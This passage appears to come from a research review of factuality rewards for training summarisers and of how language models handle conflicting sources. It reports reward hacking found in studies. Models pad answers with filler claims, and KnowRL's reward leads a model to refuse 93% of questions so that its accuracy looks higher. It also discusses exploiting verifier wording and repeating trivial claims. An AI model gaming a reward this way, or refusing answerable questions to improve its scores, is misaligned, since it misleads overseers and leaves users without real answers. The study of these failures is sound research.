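| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 96.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 0.553 | 95.4% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

Leaving out one side made a large difference here, unlike in the topic experiment. Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points but nearly halved recall, while rewarding the checklist alone left precision slightly lower than before training. The Baidu researchers prefer weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which gave the best F1 on LongWiki, but weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 did slightly better on LongFact.

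A simpler reward, which combined FActScore with the number of claims, did almost as well. When training started from a model that had already learned to reason, the researchers' method reached an F1 of 0.651 on LongWiki and the simpler reward reached 0.610. The two were almost equal on LongFact, and the simpler reward was ahead on a third set, Factory, by 0.247 to 0.242. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding the number of claims alongside precision, and less from the checklist, though the checklist does make training much faster.

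For a summariser, the checklist would be the list of key facts, and a verifier that reads the sources would replace the truthfulness model. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose also that a summary giving only the toll of 12 counts as contradicting the toll of 15, and that "jailed" counts as contradicting the fine.

| | Recall | Checklist precision | Truthfulness | Reward with 1/3 each | Reward with 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
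|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Summary 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Summary 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Summaries 2 and 3 have the same checklist scores because the checklist omits the paint, the night and the owner's escape abroad. As with Chen's λ, the order of Summaries 1 and 2 depends on a weight. If recall and checklist precision split the remaining weight equally, Summary 1 ranks above Summary 2 when truthfulness has a weight above 0.47, which is only just below the preferred weight of 1/2.

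### The price of an invention

Calculating how much a single error lowers the reward of a good summary shows what a formula encourages more directly than ranking three summaries does. Suppose a summary states five of the six key facts and nothing else. The policy could then err by adding an invented claim or by dropping one of the five facts. It could also add a claim that would supply the sixth fact if it were supported. The last column of the table gives the chance of being right above which adding that claim raises the reward on average.

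| Reward | Cost of an invention | Cost of an omission | Chance needed to add a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual F1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 45% |
| F/(T+1), λ = 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 83% |
| F/(T+1), λ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Checklist, 1/3 each | 0.06 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Checklist, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 67% |

For the checklist rewards, the calculation assumes that a false claim doesn't contradict anything on the list. If it does, it costs more.

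F1 penalises an omission more than an invention, even though it appears neutral. Adding a claim raises the expected F1 if the claim's chance of being a supported key fact is more than half the summary's current F1, a threshold that can never be above 50%. A policy trained on F1 therefore always gains by adding a claim that is more likely than not to be a supported key fact, and often gains by adding one that is probably wrong. For example, it could gain by adding that the owner had to pay a fine when there is only a 45% chance that this is true, although few editors would print the claim at those odds.

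Adding a claim raises the expected value of F/(T+1) only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the fraction's current value, so the policy has to be more certain the better its summary already is. The penalty for an invention, relative to that for an omission, also grows with the length of the text. In an answer with 30 supported claims and no errors, adding an invented claim lowers the reward 28 times as much as omitting a supported one when λ is 0, and about seven times as much when λ is 0.1. The same λ therefore balances inventions against omissions differently in a short news item and a long report.

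These figures assume a perfect verifier. If the verifier accepts every true claim and half of all false ones, the chance needed at λ = 0 falls from 83% to 67%, because a false claim has an even chance of earning credit. With the weak verifiers described earlier, a reward that looks strict may be fairly lenient in practice.

A trainer who wants to keep F1 but make inventions more expensive can use its general form:

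$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1, and a smaller β gives precision more influence. At β = 0.5, an invented claim lowers the reward for the same good summary by 0.13, while an omitted fact lowers it by 0.05. Adding a claim then raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 77% chance of being right.

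All of these settings give every unsupported claim the same weight. Jafari and colleagues' importance ratings give missing facts different weights, and a trainer could do the same for unsupported claims. If the claim that the owner went to jail counted as three unsupported claims, the precision of Summary 3 would fall from 0.83 to 0.63, matching Summary 2, which has three separate unsupported claims.

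## Do the reported gains hold up in independent tests?

In October 2026, the first independent reproduction of factuality training found little sign of the published gains. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, on models that answer from memory rather than on summarisers. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method substantially beat the untrained model on a common benchmark. No outside group appears to have run a similar test on a summariser trained with a factual reward.

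### Five methods rebuilt

The five original papers share no base model or test set, so readers could not compare their results. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, using the released code, data and models where these existed.

Two of the methods train the model on answers collected in advance. FLAME uses DPO on pairs of answers, and FactAlign uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which only requires each answer to be labelled good or bad. The other three use reinforcement learning. FAITH uses PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO.

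| Method | What training favours | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision | Biography precision 5.6 points above ordinary DPO; wins 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons | 2.6 points above; wins 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with better factual scores | F1 up 24.8 points | F1 down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Right answers, and refusals over wrong answers | Accuracy on attempted questions from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7% |
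| Chen and colleagues | Supported claims, with a bonus for relevance | Biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1% | From 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Answers that fit what the model seems to know | Precision up 1.2 points without its final retrieval stage | Up 0.3 points |

FactAlign's result is better than the table suggests. The retrained version lacked some of the original training data, and the original paper also found no gain without that data. The released FactAlign model beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1. Its answers averaged 12.0 unsupported claims, down from 14.7, and contained slightly more supported ones. KnowRL's accuracy rose as published, but mainly because the model stopped answering most questions.

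### One model, one benchmark

For the common test, all five methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each kept its own imitation stage, and the final stage trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, instead of the whole model. The trained models wrote biographies and followed fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set, and VeriScore checked their claims against web search results. GPT-4o graded their answers to short questions from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

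The table gives results for 490 biographies and, in the last column, accuracy on TruthfulQA. For the two "relevant" columns, a language model removed claims that did not address the prompt. F1 uses a target of 20 supported claims.

| | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
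| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.424 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.435 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 0.403 |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.231 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 0.170 |

Before the relevance filter, no method had significantly higher precision than the untrained model, and KnowRL's was significantly lower. After the filter, two gains were significant. One was in FAITH's precision, but its biographies were about three words long and its F1 was close to zero. The other was a gain of 0.017 in F1 for Chen's method, but this gain was not significant when the target was 23 claims instead of 20.

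Both large losses on TruthfulQA came from the imitation stage. Chen's method already scored 0.236 and FAITH 0.165 after imitation alone, and the amount of reinforcement learning used here hardly changed either score. It also changed precision and F1 on the long answers by less than three points for every method.

### Filler, one-word answers and refusals

The filler claims that Chen and colleagues' relevance bonus is meant to discourage also appeared here. In a first run, which left out the bonus by mistake, the trained model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it knew nothing about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward for this answer was 0.93 out of a possible 1, although the model's biographies had an average precision of only 0.36. The bonus would have made little difference, since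 it adds at most 0.1 to a better answer.

Such filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward rises with the number of filler claims. However, the untrained model wrote about as much filler. The relevance filter removed 1.4 of 12.0 supported claims from the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 of 10.1 from those written with Chen's method. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 20% of the untrained model's supported claims and 25% of those from Chen's method. The reward clearly fails to discourage filler, but there is only weak evidence that this short training run taught the model to write more of it.

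FAITH gives one-word answers because its imitation stage uses the short reference answers of question-answering collections. Average biography length fell from 274 words to three during that stage and stayed at three after reinforcement learning. The reward model accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so making an accepted answer longer earns no extra reward.

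KnowRL's reward makes refusal attractive. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for trying is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Refusing therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model refused 10% and got nine right, while the released KnowRL model refused 93% and got two right. Accuracy still rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35), because it is calculated only over attempted questions.

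The refusal rate also depended on the training settings. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the method's imitation stage and the paper's learning rate, it refused only 0.2% of training questions. When they left out the imitation stage or used the higher learning rate in the released code, it refused 97–100%.

### How much the scores depend on the scorer

Scoring choices can change a model's result by more than any of the five methods did. The table shows scores for the untrained model's biographies.

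| Scoring choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision, web search | 0.351 |
| Precision, web search, irrelevant claims removed | 0.283 |
| Precision, the person's Wikipedia article | 0.140 |
| F1 with a target of 5 claims | 0.442 |
| F1 with a target of 20 claims | 0.371 |
| F1 with a target of 29 claims | 0.331 |

Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for all models that wrote at length. Switching from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points, because the Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. The switch also moved FLAME and Chen's method above the untrained model, and the difference was significant for Chen's method. Whether training improved precision therefore depends partly on which source the verifier uses.

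The F1 target is the median number of claims written by the models being compared, so adding a verbose model lowers the scores of all the others. Amatya and colleagues avoided this by fixing the target in advance. How empty answers are scored can matter even more. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

The claim lists are also noisy, since two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. For the short questions, replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, but the two large losses remained.

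To check the verifier, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both found that 24 of these were not really claims. Where the two agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its mistakes thus go in the opposite direction to those of Roit and colleagues' classifier, which accepted too much. If these rates apply to biographies in general, a measured precision of 0.35 corresponds to a true precision of about 0.57:

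$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

The relevance filter had a similar bias. It was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so there was probably less filler than reported.

A policy trained with a verifier this strict would lose credit for supported claims and might learn to leave out claims that the verifier often fails to confirm.

### Limits of the reproduction

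The test of Chen's method was particularly limited. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and used a small adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model. Amatya and colleagues found a gain far below the published one, as they had predicted before scoring the results, but the full training might still work.

FAITH was also run without its retrieval stage. The complete system's published gain was about ten points, compared with 1.2 points without retrieval. On the common benchmark, FLAME was trained to imitate answers from an older, larger model, whereas the original method uses the answers of the model being trained.

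Each method ran only once on the common benchmark, and the one model tested, with 8 billion parameters, may not represent larger ones. The number of test prompts is less of a concern, because the comparison was sensitive enough to detect a gain of 0.017 in F1 and would almost certainly have detected gains close to the 20 points that Chen and colleagues published.

### What carries over to summaries

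A summariser works from fixed sources, which removes two of these measurement problems. Researchers don't have to choose between Wikipedia and the web for checking claims, and they can replace the arbitrary target number of claims with a list of key facts. Verifier error, padding and the choice of judge are still problems.

The search probably did not cause the wrong rejections in the human audit, because the annotators also judged each claim from search results, without using their own knowledge, and still found support that VeriScore had missed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested this more directly for fact-checking by having ten language models judge claims from the same evidence. All ten gave a verdict on 76 of the 215 claims, but at least seven abstained on 26 others. Some of the evidence may have been incomplete, so not every abstention was necessarily a mistake. Using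 a larger model did not reliably help. The largest of three Qwen models did best on one dataset and worst on another.

Verifier scores can also depend on wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) scored summaries with six automatic metrics before and after edits that preserved meaning, and the scores from all six changed. A policy could therefore raise its reward by using phrasing that its verifier scores higher, without changing the facts.

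A model can pad a summary with trivial or repeated claims without using outside knowledge. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision. In the warehouse case, "the fire affected a building" would earn the same credit as the evacuation of 300 people. *Core* recommends counting only informative claims that the text has not already made.

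Copying remains a problem too. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, training a model only for faithfulness raised the copied share of its answers from 39% to 73% on one set of questions and cut their average length from 74 words to 14. The answers also contained fewer of the expected short answers (27.6% of them, down from 45.5%).

The remedy in the same study is to reward each sentence separately. If c is the share of the sentence copied from the passages in runs of at least five words, the credit for a sentence s is

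$$r_s = [c < 0.5] \times [g(s,q) < 0.5] \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln g(s,P)}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

Here g(s, P) is the verifier's probability that the passages P support the sentence s, and g(s, q) is its probability that the question q alone supports s. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so copied sentences and restatements of the question get no credit. For other sentences, a support probability of 0.9 gives a credit of 0.85, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.26.

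The update then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group. The model would therefore become less likely to produce the invented claims in Summary 2 of the warehouse fire, whatever else that summary contained.

Across four models and five datasets, this method cut the unsupported share of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%. Human annotators checked one sentence per answer for 250 questions and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 comparisons and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied.

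This is better evidence than a rise in the training reward, but it comes from the method's own designers and concerns question answering. The reward also does not measure recall, and coverage of the reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Using the method for summarisation would also require a list of key facts, and a headline or topic in place of the question.

### Tests of trained summarisers

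For summarisers, some of the strongest evidence from human raters still comes from Roit and colleagues, who tested their own method. Besides the rise in attribution, the share of summaries that covered the important points rose from 62% to 78%, and the share that raters considered concise from 35% to 61%. Each summary had three raters, who all agreed about attribution in only 60% of cases. The test also used one-sentence summaries of single articles, so it provides little evidence about combining several sources.

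Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare their multi-document summaries because having people read so many long texts would have been too much work. Human raters assessed only the topic labels. A ranking can depend heavily on the scorer. On Multi-XScience, the model trained by imitation had a much higher ROUGE score than the untrained model, yet GPT-4.1 rated the untrained model's summaries better in 71 or 89 of 100 cases, depending on the order of the summaries.

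The wording of the prompt can also affect judges' verdicts. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording the prompt changed verdicts more than repeating the same prompt did, especially when judges gave ratings instead of choosing between options.

Work on clinical notes has similar limits. The GPT-5 comparison by Jhaveri and colleagues was independent of the scorer used in training, but not of the method's developers. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (*ASCRIBE*, 2026) trained a small Gemma model to write notes from conversations in Thai clinics. They report that it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro in precision and beat it by more than 10 points in completeness, but they used the same two measures as training rewards and test scores. They had checked the language-model judges behind those measures against physicians, but the judges may be less reliable on notes from a model trained to score well with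 them.

Outside researchers have tested summarisers trained on human preferences, which reward overall quality rather than facts specifically. Roit and colleagues ran their entailment classifier on Stiennon and colleagues' published summaries of Reddit posts. It classified 94.6% of them as supported by the posts, almost the same as the 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' own imitation-trained model.

Ye and colleagues tested another such summariser, a publicly released version of GPT-J. Its AlignScore was 81.5, compared with 89.6 for the version trained only by imitation. On FactCC, another automatic measure of factual consistency, the preference-trained model scored higher, with 34.1 compared with 30.9.

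## What should a summary do when its sources disagree, and what do models do?

How a summary should handle disagreement depends on why its sources differ. When a new report replaces an old one, the summary can usually give the latest figure, but when experts disagree, it should present both sides. Models are unreliable at both tasks, and unless the prompt asks about contradictions, they often give only one version.

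### Six ways for sources to differ

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the disagreements found in web search results and sets out how a good answer should respond to each type. It uses 458 questions with about nine search results each, and annotators labelled why the results differed. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of two things with the same name and treats different levels of detail as a type of conflict. The table combines the two lists, with invented variations on the warehouse fire as examples.

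| Why the sources differ | Example | What a good summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary details | One report covers the evacuation, another the investigation | Merges them |
| Differing opinions or findings | The owner blames the wiring, a union blames the owner | Attributes each view |
| Outdated report | The toll was 12 on Tuesday night and 15 on Thursday | Gives the later figure |
| Misinformation | A hoax post puts the toll at 200 | Leaves the false claim out |
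| Two things with one name | Two warehouses called Harbour Storage burned in the same year | Keeps them apart |
| Different levels of detail | One report has "this week", another "on Tuesday" | Gives the precise version |

Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary details from real disagreement by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the statements at once. That can take careful reading. Search results for when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked contradictory until the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

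The annotators found differences in 297 of the 458 cases. Of these, 115 involved complementary details, 115 involved differing opinions or research findings, and 62 involved some out-of-date pages. Only five involved misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary searches.

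Researchers disagree about some of the recommended responses, such as what to do when sources differ only in their level of detail. Cattan and colleagues don't count this as a conflict and recommend a direct answer with no hint of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues want the summary to include both levels and explain that they are compatible. The disagreement may come from their examples. Readers don't need to be told that "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" are compatible dates for the sailing of the Titanic. But Yang and colleagues include medical cases in which one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and another names the specific germ behind it, and explaining that these are compatible could prevent a misunderstanding.

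Preferring the later report can also go wrong, because a recent article may contain old information. If Source B had come out after the city's statement, it would still have repeated Source A's old toll. Cattan and colleagues let the writer decide whether to mention that older figures exist. Readers who remember the toll of 12 would probably want to know why it changed.

Only someone who knows which claim is false can leave out misinformation. If a false claim has spread widely, the summary may need to mention it to correct it.

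### Settling a disagreement or reporting it

The tolls of 12 and 15 could fit several rows of the table. Three more people may have died in hospital, in which case 15 is an update. The city may be counting three missing people whom the reporters left out, in which case both figures are right under different definitions. Or someone may have miscounted. The three sources don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

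There is a good case for settling such questions for the reader. People read summaries to avoid reading the sources, and a reader given two unexplained figures still has to do part of that work. Reporting a dispute can also mislead. If a death toll rose from 12 to 15, it would be wrong to write that the sources disagree about it. Giving every claim equal treatment can also make a baseless one seem credible. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of diverging historical narratives, warns of this "false balance" when one side is demonstrably pseudohistory.

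The same study argues that a summary should report disagreements between its sources. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, averaging them produces 8,250, a figure neither source supports. The disagreement is also a fact about the historical record that readers should learn. Readers can question a figure only if the summary includes it, and attributing the figure to its source lets them check it.

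Models are also poor at choosing the right version. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models two kinds of evidence for each question: a passage of text and some entries from a database of linked facts. GPT-5.1's answers had an F1 of 90% when both were correct, 68% when the text was false and 47% when the database entries were false. A language model had written the falsehoods to be plausible, so the tested models could rely on little except what they had learned in training. A model summarising breaking news has even less to rely on, because the event happened after its training.

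It seems safest to settle a disagreement only if the sources explain it, for example through dates or definitions, and otherwise to attribute each version. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for answers to questions in *Consensus or Conflict?*. If sources attribute 0.45°C and 0.8°C of warming to greenhouse gases, the answer should give both figures and mark the contrast with a word such as "however". For the fire, a summary could read: "The city puts the death toll at 15; earlier news reports gave 12." That sentence is accurate whichever explanation is right, and it adds only a few words.

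### Stating the balance of the evidence

Sometimes an accurate report of the disagreement isn't enough. A doctor who reads a review of clinical trials wants to know what the trials show when taken together. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, call this task synthesis. The summary's overall message should match a weighted average of what the sources found:

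$$z = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where z_j is the finding of source j and w_j its weight. In the simplest form of meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of trials, the weight is one divided by the variance of the trial's estimate, so precise trials count for more.

Suppose three small trials each find that a drug shortens an illness by four days, with a standard error of two days. A large trial finds no effect, with a standard error of half a day. Weighting by inverse variance gives each small trial a weight of 0.25 and the large one a weight of 4, so the pooled effect is 3 / 4.75, or about 0.6 days, with a margin of error of 0.9 days. A summary that says three trials found a benefit and one found none is accurate, but it would probably leave a doctor believing that the drug works.

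DeYoung and colleagues tested whether summarisers track this balance. One of their two collections came from the film site Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff condense critics' reviews into a short consensus. The site also gives each film a score, which is the share of its reviews that are positive. The researchers used a classifier to measure how positive each summary was. This measure explained 70% of the variation in the site's scores for the staff's own texts, 81% for GPT-4's summaries, and 61% for those of the best of the other models.

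GPT-4's lead disappeared when the researchers changed the mix of reviews. They took films with mixed reviews and deleted a growing share of either the positive or the negative ones. The summaries should have become more negative or positive to match, but most models responded too little, and the figure for GPT-4 fell to 46%. This may be because the models' training data included information about how critics had received the original films. The order of the reviews also affected how positive the summaries were, although it carries no information about the film.

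The other collection, medical reviews from Cochrane, gave weaker evidence. The program that judged whether a text reported a significant effect agreed with the meta-analysis for only 69% of the human-written reviews, so it could hardly show whether models did better or worse.

DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model writes five varied summaries and a program picks the one whose message is closest to the expected balance. On film reviews, this raised the explained share for the model PRIMERA from 61% to 75%. For medical reviews, the program can also decline to give a summary if no candidate fits, and with one model it did so in 36% of cases. However, the program estimated the balance of the trials by majority vote, so in the example of the four drug trials it would have picked a summary that reports an effect.

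### How much of the disagreement reaches the summary

Synthesis and reporting both require the summariser to take in what each source contributes. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested this with DiverseSumm, a collection covering 245 news stories. For each story, they wrote questions that several articles answer differently and had people check how many of the answers appeared in a summary. The answers may contradict each other, express different opinions or give complementary details.

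GPT-4's summaries were 95.6% faithful to the articles but covered only 36.6% of the answers. GPT-3.5, which could read all the articles at once, had almost the same results. Precision was high and recall low, so rewarding precision alone would have corrected little. Models drew mainly on the first and last articles and often missed those in the middle.

*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised coverage by using a statistical method, instead of the language model, to choose the content. The model first extracts key points from each article. The statistical method, a determinantal point process, then selects a varied subset, which the model rewrites as a summary. The table gives the share of DiverseSumm questions that GPT-4o, acting as judge, could answer correctly from the summary.

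| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in one prompt | 33.2% | 55.2% | 47.8% | 24.3% |
| All key points, no selection | 34.7% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Key points selected by GPT-4o | 43.7% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Key points selected statistically | 47.1% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 36.5% |

The method helped every model, though GPT-4o gained less than three points. It favours sets of points that differ from one another. In the simplest case, the score for choosing two points with similarity s is proportional to

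$$1 - s^2$$

When sources contradict each other, this method may treat the second claim as a repetition and drop it. "The fire killed 12 people" and "the fire killed 15 people" are nearly identical in wording and topic. If their similarity is 0.95, the pair scores 0.10, while the toll of 12 paired with the evacuation, at a similarity of 0.3, scores 0.91.

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses debatable questions, such as whether law school is worth the cost. A separate instance of GPT-4 represents each document, and another acts as moderator, choosing topics and putting a tailored question to the relevant instances. Their replies go into an outline that records which document supports which side, and the model writes the summary from it.

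On one set of such questions, each paragraph cited 61% of the documents on average, compared with 26% when GPT-4 read everything in a single prompt and 42% for the best competing method. Human raters rated the paragraphs 3.9 out of 5 for balance, compared with 2.7 for the single prompt. A simpler method that summarises each document separately and then merges the results scored 3.8 or 3.9 on the same questions but 3.1 on a second set.

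What counts as balanced is debatable. Balepur and colleagues measure how far a summary's citations are from an even split between the two sides, and how far they are from the split among the sources. If nine sources support one side and one supports the other, no summary can do well on both measures. They consider the even split more important for their task, but they include only questions on which both sides are equally valid, which excludes "Is the earth flat?" A news summariser can't limit itself to questions with two equally valid sides.

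Another approach is to combine the sources' views before writing the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, convert each document into a set of beliefs, combine the sets with a formal procedure that represents conflicts explicitly, and use a language model only to put the result into words. Some large models did as well when they combined the views while writing, but others did not.

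### Results by type of conflict

Yang and colleagues' collection, ContextConflict, has 5,781 cases, about 30% of them partly written by GPT-5. Three of the six types of case have a single correct answer that the model has to find. For example, in the outdated cases it has to work out which statement applied at the time in question. Cases of faulty reasoning, which aren't in the table at the start of this section, contain an argument that reaches a wrong conclusion. For the other three types, the model writes a summary that should draw on all the sources.

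To measure that, the researchers estimate how much each source contributed to the summary. They use a small language model to calculate how probable the summary's text is with and without each source, across all combinations of sources. A score of 0 means all sources contributed equally, and 100 means everything came from one. With two sources, a 65:35 split scores 30.

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
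|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers (higher is better)** | | | | |
| Outdated information | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 19.5% |
| Misinformation | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Faulty reasoning | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| **Imbalance between sources (lower is better)** | | | | |
| Two things with one name | 26.1 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| Different levels of detail | 20.2 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 34.4 |
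| Differing opinions | 29.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 36.9 |

When one source was false or out of date, even the best of these models gave a wrong answer about a third of the time or more. This supports reporting a disagreement wherever the sources don't explain it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The imbalance scores are harder to interpret. They agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. A low score also doesn't show that the summary mentions the disagreement. A summary that merges two people with the same name into one could still score low if it drew equally on both sources.

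Much of the imbalance came from the order of the sources. In Llama's summaries about things that share a name, the first source contributed 69%, although there were about three sources on average. Shuffling the sources didn't remove the advantage of whichever came first. Summaries that were faithful to the sources could still be unbalanced. On differing opinions, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had the highest share of supported claims of the seven models, at 92.5%, but an imbalance of 34.5.

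Yang and colleagues reduced the imbalance by adjusting the model's internal activations while it writes. They ran the model on each source alone, averaged the resulting activations, and pushed the activations for all the sources together towards that average. Llama's imbalance on differing opinions fell from 36.9 to 27.7, and its accuracy on outdated information doubled to 38.7%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so users of closed models can't apply it.

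### Contradictions that go unmentioned

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictions in collections of news articles in five languages. In one example, two articles gave different names for the lead singer of an invented band. They asked 12 models for the singer's name. When the articles totalled about 1,000 words, only 85 of 28,800 answers included both names. Almost all the others gave one name without expressing doubt.

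The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the models to answer with only the full name. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers, up from two of 3,000, but 63% of its answers still mentioned only one. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

Language sometimes affected which name a model gave. Models tended to pass over information in Russian and prefer information in the language of the question. Language decided the choice in at most a tenth of cases, but a summariser of international news could still under-report sources in some languages without its readers knowing.

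Repetition also affects models' answers. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes/no questions. The models changed their answers in 63–68% of cases when the documents were distinct and in 70–77% when they were paraphrases of a single text, although the paraphrases added no new evidence.

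For Llama 3.1 70B, however, one or two distinct documents were more persuasive than one or two paraphrases, and repetition gained the advantage only as the number of documents grew. Repetition also mattered less to that model when the documents already included both sides. But news agencies supply the same story to many outlets, so a set of articles can easily repeat one report many times. In the warehouse example, Source B's repetition of the toll of 12 could make a model more likely to choose that figure.

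### Detecting a conflict and reporting it

Naphade also found that models detected conflicts in about 90% of cases. This result differs from the case of the unmentioned singer mainly because the task was different. To test detection, he asked the models to label each document as supporting "yes" or "no", which required them to compare the sources. A request for a name or a summary doesn't require that comparison, since a model can write a fluent, fully supported answer from one source alone.

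The 90% figure also does not measure false alarms. Every question in Naphade's collection came with documents on both sides, so a model that always reported a conflict would have scored 100%. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Lovering and colleagues (2025), in which leading models were explicitly told to look for inconsistencies. The models found about 60% of planted contradictions, and only about half of the naturally occurring contradictions they reported were real.

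Even so, failure to detect conflicts can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations alone whether its sources conflicted. For most types of conflict, the classifier ranked a conflicting case above a consistent one more than 85% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the conflict, although this doesn't prove that the model uses it when writing.

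Models can also notice that instructions conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas to follow. When asked whether the two were compatible, the models raised the problem in 96% of answers. During ordinary tasks, they stated the incompatibility in 7% of answers, hinted at a tension in 43% and mentioned nothing in 50%. Models may not handle conflicting sources in the same way, but in both cases the user learns of the problem mainly by asking.

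Rewarding factual precision and recall may do little to close this gap, because neither score measures whether the summary states that the sources conflict.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to identify conflicts in the prompt. Cattan and colleagues found that answers improved substantially when models first reasoned about what kind of conflict the sources contained, though many answers were still inappropriate. Nachshoni and colleagues report that models can pick one of the conflicting answers, invent a way to reconcile them, or refuse to answer. While building their test collection, Nachshoni and colleagues also found that even leading models often reported conflicts between sources that agreed, so they had people write the questions and label the conflicts.

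## How can the handling of a disagreement be scored?

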